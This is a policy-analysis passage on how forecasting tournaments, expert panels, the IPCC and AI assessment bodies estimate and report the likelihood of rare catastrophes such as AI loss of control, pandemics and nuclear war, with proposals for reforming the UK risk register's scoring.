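The rows on AI and nuclear war show the answers of experts in those fields. The figure for AI catastrophe is the median of only 30 experts' answers.

The institute left catastrophe from engineered pathogens out of the tournament's main questions because its funders worried about spreading dangerous information. It asked most participants about pathogens only once, in a survey afterwards, and nobody debated the answers. The superforecasters' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 were 0.8% for engineered pathogens and 1% for natural ones.

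*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) reports that on the questions where the two sides differed most, such as extinction caused by AI, participants disagreed nearly as much at the end as at the beginning. The institute had expected argument to bring them together. So discussion did not wear down dissenters here, as critics feared it would, even after four months and with money on offer for persuading people.

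Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, thought participants might have sought evidence that confirmed their views as the prospect of being proved wrong became more distant. As evidence, they noted that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried everyone else was.

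Practical problems probably contributed to the stalemate. In comments below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one participant recalled waiting more than a week for replies and being on a team with about a dozen mostly anonymous users. Another wanted calls instead of comment threads. A reader calculated that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. These comments come from only a few people, but they are a reason not to read too much into the stalemate.

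Who was recruited affected the forecasts more than discussion did. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement with a strong interest in catastrophic risks, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. A later project by the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%.

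When views are this far apart, a panel's median can depend on a single member. If eleven sceptics each gave their camp's figure of 0.12% and ten worried members each gave theirs of 20%, the median would be 0.12%. Replacing one sceptic with a worried member would raise the median to 20%, but the mean only from 9.6% to 10.5%.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both were far more accurate than educated members of the public.

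Both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025, when it did so, and experts had given it 8.6%. On three standard tests of language models, superforecasters put the chance that AI would reach the scores it did at 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%, while experts put it at 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%.

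These four results were not independent, because rapid progress in AI makes each of them more likely. If they had been, the superforecasters' figures would imply a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four happening, and the experts' figures 1 in 500. When questions are linked like this, a group that shares one wrong assumption can be badly wrong about many of them at once, and adding more members who share it won't help.

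The same participants, using the same procedure, made the opposite mistake on climate technology and overestimated how fast it would change. The median superforecaster expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the median expert expected $3.50, but the actual price was $7.50. Participants also expected machines to remove at least thirty times as much carbon dioxide from the air as they actually removed.

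Taking the median made forecasts about one standard deviation more accurate than those of a typical participant. That is good evidence for using medians on ordinary questions, but little evidence about catastrophes. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule of always predicting no change, but this too is little evidence about catastrophes. The rule did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen, and in December 2019 it would have forecast no pandemic.

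The institute also hoped that short-term accuracy would show whose long-term views to trust, but it found no correlation between accuracy on the 38 questions and estimates of the risks by 2100. The answers to more questions will be known in 2030.

### Catastrophe forecasts from 2025 and 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel surveys the same group repeatedly so that researchers can see how individuals change their minds. Its ninth survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives estimates for two scenarios. In one, AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant. In the other, AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

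The median expert gave a 0.08% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100 if progress is slow, and 1%, 5% and 10% if it is rapid. The threshold for a catastrophe was the same as in the tournament. With rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and experts typically attributed two-thirds of that risk to AI.

Optimists and pessimists both wrote that rapid progress leaves society less time to adapt, but they disagreed about whether smaller disasters would come first and frighten governments into acting before the death toll reached 10% of humanity.

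The panel gave 10% even when assuming rapid AI progress, which is lower than the 12% that the tournament's AI experts gave in 2022 without that assumption. AI has since advanced faster than the tournament's participants expected, which should have raised estimates. The most likely explanation for the lower figure is that the institute asked different people.

Members of the public are not consistently more alarmed than specialists either. In the nuclear survey, their median was the highest of the three groups. But when the panel asked about a smaller AI disaster by 2050, killing at least 50 people or causing $100 billion of damage, the public put the probability at 35%, experts at 62% and superforecasters at 70%.

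The Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave far higher estimates. In three rounds in late 2025, experts rated 24 risks from AI. The panel gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if governments and companies took no extra precautions. Even with cost-effective precautions, it put five above 10%. The table compares estimates for 2030.

| Exercise | Group | Meaning of catastrophe | Chance by 2030 |
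|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | Superforecasters | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.01% |
| Persuasion Tournament, 2022 | AI experts | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.35% |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | Experts | Over 10% of humanity dies | 0.08% |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | Experts | Over 10% of humanity dies | 1% |
| Delphi study, 2025, AI with dangerous capabilities | Experts on that risk | For example, over 1 million deaths or $100 billion lost | 21.5% |

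Much of the difference comes from how the studies define catastrophe. A loss of $100 billion is far less extreme than the death of more than 800 million people, and the Delphi study's catastrophes also included harms not measured in money, such as the collapse of democratic norms. The Delphi figures are also means, while the others are medians.

The answer format may also have raised the estimates. Experts spread their probability across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no idea who weighted each level equally would give catastrophe 20%, close to the panel's 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. The similarity could be a coincidence, since other risks got lower estimates.

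Still, the study is hard to reconcile with the view that consensus methods always shrink extreme risks. Its 272 specialists answered anonymously, saw one another's reasons, and ended with estimates that many forecasters would find alarming. Saeri and colleagues have made their data public, and if the data include every round, researchers can check whether the first estimates were even higher.

### Scoring tiny probabilities

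*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies slow feedback and the lack of good short-term substitutes for it as the main obstacles to using forecasting tournaments for existential risks.

The Brier score hardly distinguishes one tiny probability from another. If an event happens 1% of the time, a forecaster who always says 0% will average 0.0100 over many questions, and one who always says 3% will average 0.0103. Lower scores are better, so the forecaster who called the event impossible does better. *The problem with the Brier score* argues that the rule therefore encourages very small or zero probabilities. A logarithmic score avoids this by giving an unlimited penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens.

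Scoring rules cannot make up for the missing outcomes, though. If the world reaches 2100 without an AI catastrophe, that will be only weak evidence for the sceptics' forecast of 0.12% over the worried group's 20%, because the result is only 1.25 times as likely under the sceptics' forecast (0.9988/0.80).

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's views, gives a quicker but doubtful answer. In the tournament, the top fifth of AI experts on this measure gave a median probability of 3% for AI catastrophe by 2100, against 12% for all AI experts, but that top fifth was only five people. The superforecasters' advantage at reciprocal scoring came from predicting one another, and many of them have spent years discussing forecasts together.

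### Small chances described and small chances lived with

Morris reports that people usually treat a very unlikely event as impossible, but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Psychologists draw a similar contrast between probabilities that people read about and those they learn from experience.

Experience of rare disasters misleads mainly because it covers too few years. An official with a twenty-year career has an 82% chance (0.99^20) of never seeing a disaster that strikes in 1% of years, and may reasonably feel that such disasters don't happen. Britain's assessors were in that position with emerging diseases, after three outbreaks that stayed contained. A foresight workshop can lead participants to overestimate the risk if it gives them a vivid account of a disaster before asking how likely it is. A government can therefore underestimate a disaster in its risk register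 and overestimate it in its scenario exercises.

The wording of the question can matter even more. According to a reader's comment on the tournament's announcement, when the institute asked members of the public about the chance of human extinction, those who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than those who answered in percentages. People seldom see percentages below 1 in daily life, so they may write 1% to mean "almost impossible". Those used to lottery odds may write 1 in 10 million to mean the same thing.

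An employee of the institute replied in the comments that the size of the effect had surprised the staff. He expected it to be weaker among superforecasters, who regularly work with probabilities, and among experts, most of whom already had settled views. That is plausible, but as another reader objected, even an effect a thousand times smaller would matter a great deal.

Such errors are large enough to change policy. Among 8.2 billion people, a 0.001% chance of extinction means 82,000 expected deaths, and a 0.000001% chance means 82. Few people could say which probability is closer to what they believe. Some supporters of the precautionary principle conclude that governments should assume the higher one. A critic of high estimates could answer that people round tiny probabilities up far more often than down, so the lower one is probably closer to the truth.

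### A bias that depends on procedure

Two of the institute's studies show how unstable these forecasts are. In 2022, the median superforecaster gave a 1.83% chance that a nuclear war would kill more than 10% of humanity, over 800 million people, by 2050. In the nuclear survey two years later, the median superforecaster gave a 1% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The smaller disaster should be more likely, and the extra five years explain only part of the gap. The differences in participants and questions between the two surveys were enough to reverse the order.

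The evidence suggests that some common procedures lower expert groups' estimates of rare catastrophes, including reporting only the median, circulating numbers without reasons, and pushing averages towards zero. Other procedures inflate the estimates, including coarse severity scales, percentages, and panels recruited from people who already worry about the danger. The evidence therefore does not show that expert groups consistently underrate rare catastrophes. Critics who look only at official risk registers will mostly see underestimates, because registers rely on past events and small panels of officials.

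Experiments could measure the size of each effect. Morris described plans to test skilled forecasters in simulated worlds where the researchers know the true probabilities, and to ask people whether a risk is larger or smaller than, say, the chance of being struck by lightning. A government could run a cheaper test in its next risk assessment. It could randomly assign half its experts to give percentages and half to give odds, then publish both sets of first answers.

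## What happens when governments must approve the text

Even when experts estimate the risk of a rare disaster well, officials may weaken the warning before publishing it. Outsiders seldom see this happen with a national risk register, because departments argue over the wording in private. They can see far more at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body through which 195 governments assess climate science. Researchers have observed its approval meetings, and reporters from the Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a specialist news service, record which country asked for which change.

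### How line-by-line approval works

IPCC scientists write reports of more than 1,000 pages, and a smaller team condenses each one into a summary for policymakers of about 30 pages. According to the IPCC (2024), government delegates "approve" the summary by discussing it line by line until they agree on all of it. They only "accept" the full report, endorsing it as a balanced account without negotiating its wording.

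*The Politics of Approval*, an academic study based on interviews and observation, describes how the meetings work. The chair projects a passage onto a screen and delegates propose changes. The scientists who wrote the passage say whether each change is consistent with the full report. If the delegates can't agree, the most interested of them work out new wording with the scientists in a side room. The meeting usually lasts about five days and runs through the final night. A country that still objects can ask the panel to record its view. In 1995 Saudi Arabia dropped an objection when it would have been the only country named in a footnote.

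Governments have weakened and removed text. In 2014, while negotiating what became the Paris Agreement, they disagreed about whether a summary should group countries by income, which could have affected how much each was expected to cut its emissions. After three days without agreement, they deleted four figures and all the related paragraphs. In 2022 Saudi delegates tried at least seven times to add "unabated" to passages on cutting emissions, which would leave room for burning fossil fuels with carbon capture. The 2022 summary grew from 31 pages to 53 during approval. In 2023 the United States, China and Saudi Arabia were among the countries that weakened the next summary, according to EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text*.

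Other attempts to weaken the text fail, and some governments side with the scientists. In 2007 China and Saudi Arabia tried to qualify the finding that human emissions had "very likely" caused most of the recent warming, but the published summary kept those words. Three Caribbean states made about 6% of the recorded interventions in the latest round of reports, often in support of the scientists.

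Most of these disputes were about which countries are to blame for climate change and who should bear the cost of dealing with it. None was about an unlikely catastrophe. The disputes are therefore good evidence that governments soften text that could hurt their interests, but weak evidence that they soften warnings about unlikely catastrophes.

### The sea-level estimate of 2007

The best-known climate dispute about a tail risk began with the scientists' own projection. In 2007 the IPCC projected that the sea would rise by 18–59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in ice flow from Greenland and Antarctica into the sea, because scientists couldn't yet model it well. The 2001 report had given a top figure of 88 centimetres, so readers comparing the two might have thought the danger had shrunk. The 2007 summary's text did warn that the top of the range would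 rise by 10–20 centimetres if ice flow increased in step with warming, and that scientists could not exclude larger rises.

In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement draws attention to the expected outcome. The numerical estimate of that outcome then becomes an anchor for policymakers, even when they hear that the true value could be very different. Governments no longer needed the IPCC to establish that climate science was credible, they wrote, so it should explore the extreme possibilities that "consensus may exclude or downplay". Michael Oppenheimer had himself been a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum.

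A letter in *Science*, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), called several statements by Oppenheimer and colleagues misleading, including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk. The summary did contain the caveat, but a coastal engineer who needs one number will use 59 centimetres and ignore it. Later projections were higher, according to *Experts say the IPCC underestimated future sea level rise* (Abraham, 2013). That supports the claim that the IPCC understated the risk more strongly than the claim that consensus was the cause, because a scientist working alone with the same models would have had the same gap.

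Scientists may also be too cautious before any government sees a draft. The climate scientist James Hansen (2007) suspected a "John Mercer effect", named after a researcher who warned in 1978 that the West Antarctic ice sheet could disintegrate and raise the sea by several metres. Hansen based this on his own impression that other scientists treated those who called Mercer alarmist as more authoritative, and that cautious scientists fared better when applying for funding. In 2013 Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes, Oppenheimer and a fourth colleague made a broader case. They reviewed studies that compared climate projections with what happened, and found that scientists had underestimated some important changes and less often overestimated them. They concluded that professional norms such as restraint and objectivity lead scientists to err "on the side of least drama".

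This claim is about climate scientists and may not hold in every field. AI specialists in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues gave very dramatic estimates, perhaps because their profession has no established norm of restraint in discussing catastrophe.

### The IPCC's remedy

In their 2021 report, IPCC scientists separated what they understood fairly well from what they did not. If emissions are very high, they expect the sea to rise by 63–101 centimetres by 2100, a range they call "likely", meaning a chance of at least 66%. They also described a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome, a rise of nearly two metres, which they could not rule out because they were so uncertain about the ice sheets. If the sea rose that much, a wall built for the top of the 2007 range would be about 1.4 metres too low.

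Governments approved that passage line by line. They also approved a general statement that unlikely outcomes, such as the collapse of an ice sheet, are part of risk assessment. So governments can approve a text that includes an extreme outcome if the writers give the outcome its own place and don't have to agree on its probability. The IPCC took 14 years to adopt this approach and did not need to change its approval rules.

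Planners could copy this format for pandemics and nuclear war. An ice sheet holds a known amount of water, so scientists can say how far the sea would rise if part of it collapsed, even if they can't say how likely that is. Health planners can likewise estimate the harm a pandemic would do from infection and death rates, and nuclear planners can estimate the harm a war would do from numbers of weapons. The format suits loss of control of AI less well, because experts disagree about how it would happen as well as how likely it is.

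Line-by-line approval would probably work worse for AI than for climate change. IPCC scientists can reject a change because it contradicts a very large published literature. The literature on AI risk is smaller and changes quickly, so a delegate who wanted softer wording would have more room to argue. Requiring consensus on every sentence would also let the United States or China hold up a warning about systems that its own companies sell. Institutions in the two countries produced 94 of the 107 notable AI models of 2025, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

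Speed is another difference. The IPCC completes a full assessment every six to eight years. Even at the seven-month doubling time that the OECD used, the length of software tasks that AI can complete would grow about 4,000-fold in seven years. But approval meetings take only a week or two of the IPCC's cycle, and an AI body could hold them every year if it wrote shorter reports.

The lack of an AI treaty comparable to the UN climate treaty would make it easier for governments to approve a text on AI, at least for now. IPCC delegates fight over words largely because negotiators will use them in talks under the climate treaty, while a sentence about AI commits governments to less.

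### AI reports that their writers control

For AI, governments have so far left the text to experts. At the AI Safety Summit in 2023, they asked for a regular scientific report. Twenty-nine nations, the UN, the OECD and the European Union each nominated one member of an advisory panel. More than 100 independent experts, led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the 2026 edition with "full discretion over the report's content", according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026).

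The 2025 edition reported broad agreement that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, but disagreement about the next several years. Some experts thought loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it had a modest likelihood but deserved attention because the harm could be so severe. Presenting these views separately is more useful than giving a single compromise estimate, but the 2025 edition, like the OECD in 2024, did not report how many experts held each view.

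When Bengio and a colleague presented the draft to the OECD's expert group on AI futures in November 2024, they said that experts disagreed about some risks mainly because of different views on how fast AI would advance (summarised in OECD 2024). If they were right, the rapid progress since then should have changed some sceptics' minds. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues still judged that AI lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, but found that it was improving at relevant ones, such as working autonomously.

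The UN now has its own body, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The Secretary-General recommended 40 of more than 2,600 applicants, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity, and their findings "are not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), a research group at the University of Oxford, had proposed that an advisory council approve each report, by a two-thirds majority if it could not reach consensus. Under that rule, it would take about a third of the council, rather than a single member, to block a sentence.

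The panel held its first meeting on 3 March 2026 and published its preliminary report on 1 July. The report's language on risk does not seem softened. The panel's members, who include people from the United States, China and Russia, wrote that "reliable methods for retaining control over highly autonomous AI systems are lacking" and warned that the gap between AI's abilities and the methods for managing its risks could lead to catastrophic outcomes.

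The report gives less information about how likely such an outcome is. The panel's mandate includes documenting disagreement, and its members did so on the economy, where forecasts run from a productivity gain of under 1% in ten years to a tenfold rise in output. They gave no such range for loss of control. They also left out what a catastrophe might look like and how many people it might harm. The disclaimer describes a "broad consensus" and adds that no member has to endorse every point, but readers can't tell which points members disputed. The problem that Oppenheimer and colleagues described can therefore arise even without government approval, because forty experts who want a common text can hide their differences. The panel had only four months, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027.

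The UN report is also only weak independent confirmation of the Safety Report. Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the Safety Report as evidence.

The IPCC argues that government endorsement underpins a report's authority, since a minister can't easily dismiss a text that the minister's own officials agreed to. A report drafted without governments lacks this advantage, but the advantage is limited. In December 2018 the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, although governments had approved its summary two months earlier.

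### Topics that nobody commissions

Softened warnings and missing ones arise at different stages and need different remedies, though critics of official approval often treat them as the same fault. When delegates soften a sentence, scientists in the room know about it and can publish the original, as some did in *Science* after the deletions of 2014. That remedy isn't available when governments never ask for a study, because no draft exists.

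Governments have influence at this earlier stage even where they have none over the text.

| Body | Governments' influence before the writing | Control of the final text |
|---|---|---|
| IPCC | They elect the leadership, nominate authors and approve the outline | Governments approve summaries line by line, and scientists check each change against the full report |
| International AI Safety Report | They asked for the report and nominated advisers | The chair and the independent experts |
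| UN scientific panel on AI | They set the mandate and appoint the members | The 40 members |

The mandate of the UN's AI panel keeps some catastrophic risks out of its reports, however candid its members are. The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) limits the panel's work to "the non-military domain". Its members can write freely about loss of control, but not about AI that advises a commander during a nuclear crisis. They also took the limit to exclude chemical and biological misuse wherever it concerns the military. They did consider misuse by private groups, but listed it among the subjects on which they could not yet draw confident conclusions.

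Governments similarly went decades without commissioning a broad UN study of the effects of nuclear war. In the IPCC, the argument over income groups that ended in the deletions of 2014 began years earlier, when governments approved the outline and large emitters tried to keep the subject out of the chapter headings.

Governments can also use this power to add a danger to a report. Small island states argued for years that a limit of 2°C would not protect them. The Paris Agreement negotiators then invited the IPCC to study 1.5°C, a target that few scientists had examined. The states that most fear a disaster may therefore draw more attention to it by requesting a study than by defending a sentence during the approval of a report.

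Reserving formal OECD publications for agreed subjects affects which papers are commissioned more than how they are worded, because writers can still take up a contested danger in a working paper. Informal papers can also influence other reports. The one by Hobbs and colleagues on AI's paths to 2030 contributed to the 2026 Safety Report. The risk is that loss of control of AI stays permanently confined to exploratory work because some government always objects.

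At the November 2024 meeting, one of the OECD's experts suggested that the group collect its members' opinions and publish how they were distributed, without trying to agree. If 13 of 65 experts thought that loss of control before 2035 was likely, the OECD could report the figure as 20% in a formal publication. Governments could approve the count as accurate without sharing any of the opinions.

The General Assembly may reconsider the terms of the UN's AI panel in its 2027–28 session, when it reviews its wider agreement on digital technology. Governments that want an assessment of AI in nuclear command could then propose removing the panel's military exclusion or having a separate body study the subject.

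## Changes to how risks are scored and judgements combined

The OECD expert's proposal to publish a count of members' opinions would change how a body combines judgements, regardless of who approves the text. Critics of risk registers have suggested several other numerical changes. Britain has gone furthest with the simplest, which is to assess risks over a longer period.

### Longer time windows

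A disaster with a 2% chance of happening in any one year has about an 18% chance of happening at least once in ten years (1 − 0.98^10). Over two years, the period that British officials adopted in 2019, the chance is only about 4%. The disaster would score 4 on the register's likelihood scale over ten years and 3 over two.

A longer time window raises the likelihood of every steady risk but seldom changes their ranking. The length of the window matters more when a risk is growing. The table compares three invented risks. The third starts at 0.01% a year and grows by 58% a year, reaching 1% a year after a decade, as the danger from a new technology might.

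| Window | Steady risk, 2% a year | Steady risk, 0.1% a year | Growing risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 4% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| 5 years | 10% | 0.5% | 0.15% |
| 10 years | 18% | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 15 years | 26% | 1.5% | 16% |

A five-year window still puts the growing danger last. Over 15 years it is about ten times as likely as the steady 0.1% risk.

In December 2021 a UK House of Lords committee published *Preparing for Extreme Risks*, after hearing 85 witnesses and seeing a restricted version of the national assessment. Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that with a two-year outlook "you get the wrong answer". The committee asked the government to assess all risks over five years, and to assess those that are chronic, unlikely or especially serious over 15 years as well.

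In the Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022), officials agreed to look up to five years ahead where possible, but kept two years for malicious risks because they considered the uncertainty beyond that "unacceptably high". The 2023 register made this change, which the Centre for Long-Term Resilience welcomed. The government did not introduce the longer assessments. In a January 2023 debate, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Martin Rees, an astronomer and member of the House of Lords, argued for planning perhaps 20 years ahead because the threat from engineered pandemics is probably rising every year. An early British national security assessment did look 20 years ahead, according to the UK government's *Fact Sheet 2*.

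Using two time periods on one chart also creates a new distortion. If a natural outbreak and a deliberate attack each have a 2% chance a year, the outbreak scores 4 for likelihood and the attack scores 3, because officials assess the outbreak over five years and the attack over a shorter period. Someone comparing the two on the chart would wrongly conclude that the attack is less likely.

The main objection to longer windows came from Roger Hargreaves, who ran the Cabinet Office team responsible for the assessment. He told the committee that officials can describe a risk in more detail over a short period and are less sure how it will change over a long one. That is true, but officials can express uncertainty with a wide range, whereas a two-year limit in effect treats later danger as zero. The limit also doesn't suit longer preparations, such as a flood barrier that takes ten years to build.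 Officials could meet both concerns by publishing the chance of an event in the coming year beside a rough range for its yearly chance 15 years from now.

### Severity scales without a low ceiling

The British impact scale stops at 5, which covers any toll above 1,000 deaths. Hilton showed in *Written evidence (RSK0092)* that the scale has the same problem with economic damage. Each level is ten times the one below, up to £10 billion, where the scale ends. If it continued, the financial crisis of 2008–09, which cost more than £1 trillion, would score 7.

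A scale for deaths could work the same way. Level 1 would cover fewer than 10 deaths, level 2 10 to 99, and each further level tolls ten times as large, with no top level. The table rescores two official scenarios by deaths alone: the UK Health Security Agency's long heatwave, with a chance above 25%, and the register's pandemic, at 5–25%. The last two columns show the likelihood score multiplied by the score for deaths.

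| Scenario | Deaths | Likelihood score | Deaths score, register | Deaths score, factors of ten | Product, register | Product, factors of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long heatwave | 2,000 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 25 | 20 |
| Pandemic | 840,000 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 20 | 24 |

The heatwave ranks first on the register's scale, but the pandemic ranks first on the new one. The new order is right if expected deaths are the test. The heatwave would kill about 2,000 people even if it were certain to happen, while a 5% chance of the pandemic means 42,000 expected deaths. Preparation can also lower a risk's score on the new scale. Cutting the pandemic's death toll by 99%, for example, would lower its score from 6 to 4.

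Removing the ceiling doesn't help with the rarest disasters, however, because any probability below 0.2% still scores 1 for likelihood. The engineered virus described earlier, with a 0.1% chance of killing five million people, would score 7 × 1 = 7, while the flood with a 30% chance of killing 100 people would still score 3 × 5 = 15. To correct this, officials would have to lower the likelihood score by one point for each tenfold drop in probability, then add the two scores instead of multiplying them. If 5 means a chance of 10% or more, 4 means 1–10% and 3 means 0.1–1%, the virus gets 7 + 3 = 10 and the flood 3 + 5 = 8. Each point stands for a factor of ten, so the two-point gap correctly matches an expected death toll roughly a hundred times higher for the virus.

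The strongest objection to open scales is that they give the highest scores to the largest disasters anyone can imagine. A scenario with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing all 67 million people in Britain has an expected toll of 6,700 deaths, more than the virus. If the true chance is 1 in 10 million, the expected toll is about 7. Few experts could tell those two probabilities apart, so the ranking would depend on the least reliable number in the calculation. Officials could reduce the problem by printing a score for the quality of the evidence beside each probability, as a review for the British government recommended in 2012, according to Hilton.

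A scoring scale cannot make up for a badly chosen scenario. Hilton compared the financial crisis scenario in the 2020 register with an estimate that other parts of the government had used, a 4.5% chance of losses of about £1.2 trillion. The register's scenario appeared to be ten times less likely and 10,000 times less costly.

Britain has kept its ceiling on severity scores, and the UN's seven-point scale has one too. But British officials seem to have dealt with a related fault, the averaging of a risk's scores for different kinds of harm. John Beddington, a former chief scientific adviser, told the Lords committee that such an average was not meaningful. With seven kinds of harm, a disaster that scored 5 for one and 1 for the other six would average about 1.6. The UK government says in its 2026 guide that the most severe of the seven now drive the overall score.

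### A separate list for risks of unknown likelihood

For some dangers, any likelihood score is a guess. The Lords committee noted that estimates can be uncertain by a factor of ten or more. The upper limit of each middle band on the British scale is only about five times the lower limit, so a risk could fall into any of two or three bands. The committee concluded that the chart may create "a false sense of confidence". It wanted a second chart that plots impact against vulnerability, meaning how badly the country would cope, and a short list of very high-consequence risks.

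The Royal Academy of Engineering proposed something similar, a chart of impact against preparedness. For each disaster, officials would list what exists to prevent it, limit the harm, respond and recover, and who is responsible for each part. Then they would look for gaps.

The table shows how such a ranking could work, with invented figures. It contains no probabilities.

| Danger | Deaths without preparation | Share that existing plans would prevent | Deaths remaining |
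|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | 5,000,000 | 10% | 4,500,000 |
| Famine after a distant nuclear war | 2,000,000 | 25% | 1,500,000 |
| Severe influenza | 840,000 | 50% | 420,000 |

Officials would next ask how much it would cost to close each gap. Some rare disasters may be cheap to prepare for. Hilton's example is a volcanic eruption large enough to stop food production worldwide, which might happen once in 100,000 years. He cites researchers who think governments could prepare cheaply by storing mushroom spores and bacteria that can be grown on wood for food. The same stores might help after a nuclear war, but officials are likely to miss this connection if they assess each danger alone.

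Grouping risks by how much is known about them would also help. Ortwin Renn, a German risk researcher, sorts them into six classes named after Greek myths. "Cyclops" risks have a high impact and a very uncertain likelihood, which describes a pandemic from an unknown pathogen. For "Pythia" risks, both are highly uncertain, which describes loss of control of AI. Germany, the Netherlands and Switzerland use variations of the system, according to the Lords committee.

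The best reason for caution about ranking risks by vulnerability is that a government can be as wrong about its preparedness as about likelihood. The Royal Academy of Engineering suggested the Global Health Security Index, which scores countries on their readiness for disease outbreaks, as a possible model. Hilton points out that in 2019 the index rated Britain one of the countries best prepared for a pandemic. If officials had ranked risks by vulnerability that year, they would probably have moved pandemics down the list, months before COVID-19. Measured results from exercises, such as how many people a testing system can handle in a week, would be harder to get wrong than an index of plans and institutions.

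The academy acknowledged other drawbacks. Ministers might cut funding for a risk because the country is well prepared for it. Likelihood is also useful for natural hazards with long records, and for disasters where the response can't be expanded quickly. A list that ignores likelihood needs another test for entry, or it will fill up with far-fetched scenarios. One possible test is whether specialists can describe each step from cause to disaster and an independent panel can't rule out any step.

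Britain has not adopted a more focused vulnerability approach. The Cabinet Office agreed in 2022 only to "consider" one, and the 2026 register still plots impact against likelihood. A sudden loss of control over AI does not fit the separate analysis of chronic risks, which covers slow ones, and nobody can estimate its likelihood well enough to place it on the register's chart. The House of Lords National Resilience Committee's *Are we ready?* (November 2026) found that most British plans still deal with one emergency at a time, instead of several that happen together or set each other off.

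### Publishing the spread of answers

A single combined estimate can hide a useful choice. Nine of the ten experts who assessed the engineered virus put the chance at 0.1%, and one put it at 10%. Suppose preparing for it would cost £1 billion and avoid £50 billion of damage if it struck. Preparation would then be worth £50 million on average at the median of 0.1%, and £545 million at the mean of 1.09%. Both are less than the cost, so ministers should not pay for it on either estimate.

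If ministers see all ten answers, they can also commission a study to find out whether the dissenter is right. If each expert is equally likely to have the correct figure, there is a 10% chance that the true probability is 10%, in which case preparation is worth £5 billion, a net gain of £4 billion. A study that settled the question would therefore be worth about £400 million, and might cost a few million. Ministers could not tell from the median or the mean that the study was worth commissioning.

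Officials may need a study even when experts closely agree, because agreement does not show that they are right. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Roger Cooke (2025), a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, analysed 40 panels in which 698 experts estimated quantities whose true values were known or became known later. He found that agreement did not predict how accurate a panel was. The experts who agreed most with their colleagues tended to be the better ones on panels that were accurate overall and the worse ones on panels that were not. Officials can't tell before the event which kind of panel they have.

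For some risks, publishing the dissenters' reasons would be reckless. The expert who gave 10% knew the relevant laboratory techniques, and the explanation could help someone use them. Officials could publish the ten numbers and keep the reasons in the classified assessment, where ministers can read them. A wide spread also lets ministers choose whichever figure suits them, but with the numbers published, they would have to do so openly.

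The British register gives each scenario one likelihood score, and readers can't see whether the experts who reviewed it disagreed. Switzerland has a partial alternative. According to Hilton, its government sends the national risk assessment to the Paul Scherrer Institute, a research centre, for an independent second opinion. Publishing both assessments would show readers where they differ.

### Weighting experts by tested accuracy

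Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to the judgements of experts who do well in a test. Organisers ask each expert an average of about 14 calibration questions from the expert's own field. The organisers know the answers or will learn them soon, but the experts don't. For example, organisers might ask a virologist how many people caught a particular virus in an outbreak whose final figures are not yet public.

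For each question, the virologist gives a low, a middle and a high value, which the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below, respectively. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should find one true answer below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value. An expert with exactly that pattern scores 1, while an overconfident one who finds four true answers below the low value and four above the high value scores about 0.006. Cooke's method also rewards narrow ranges, so nobody can do well by giving uselessly wide ones.

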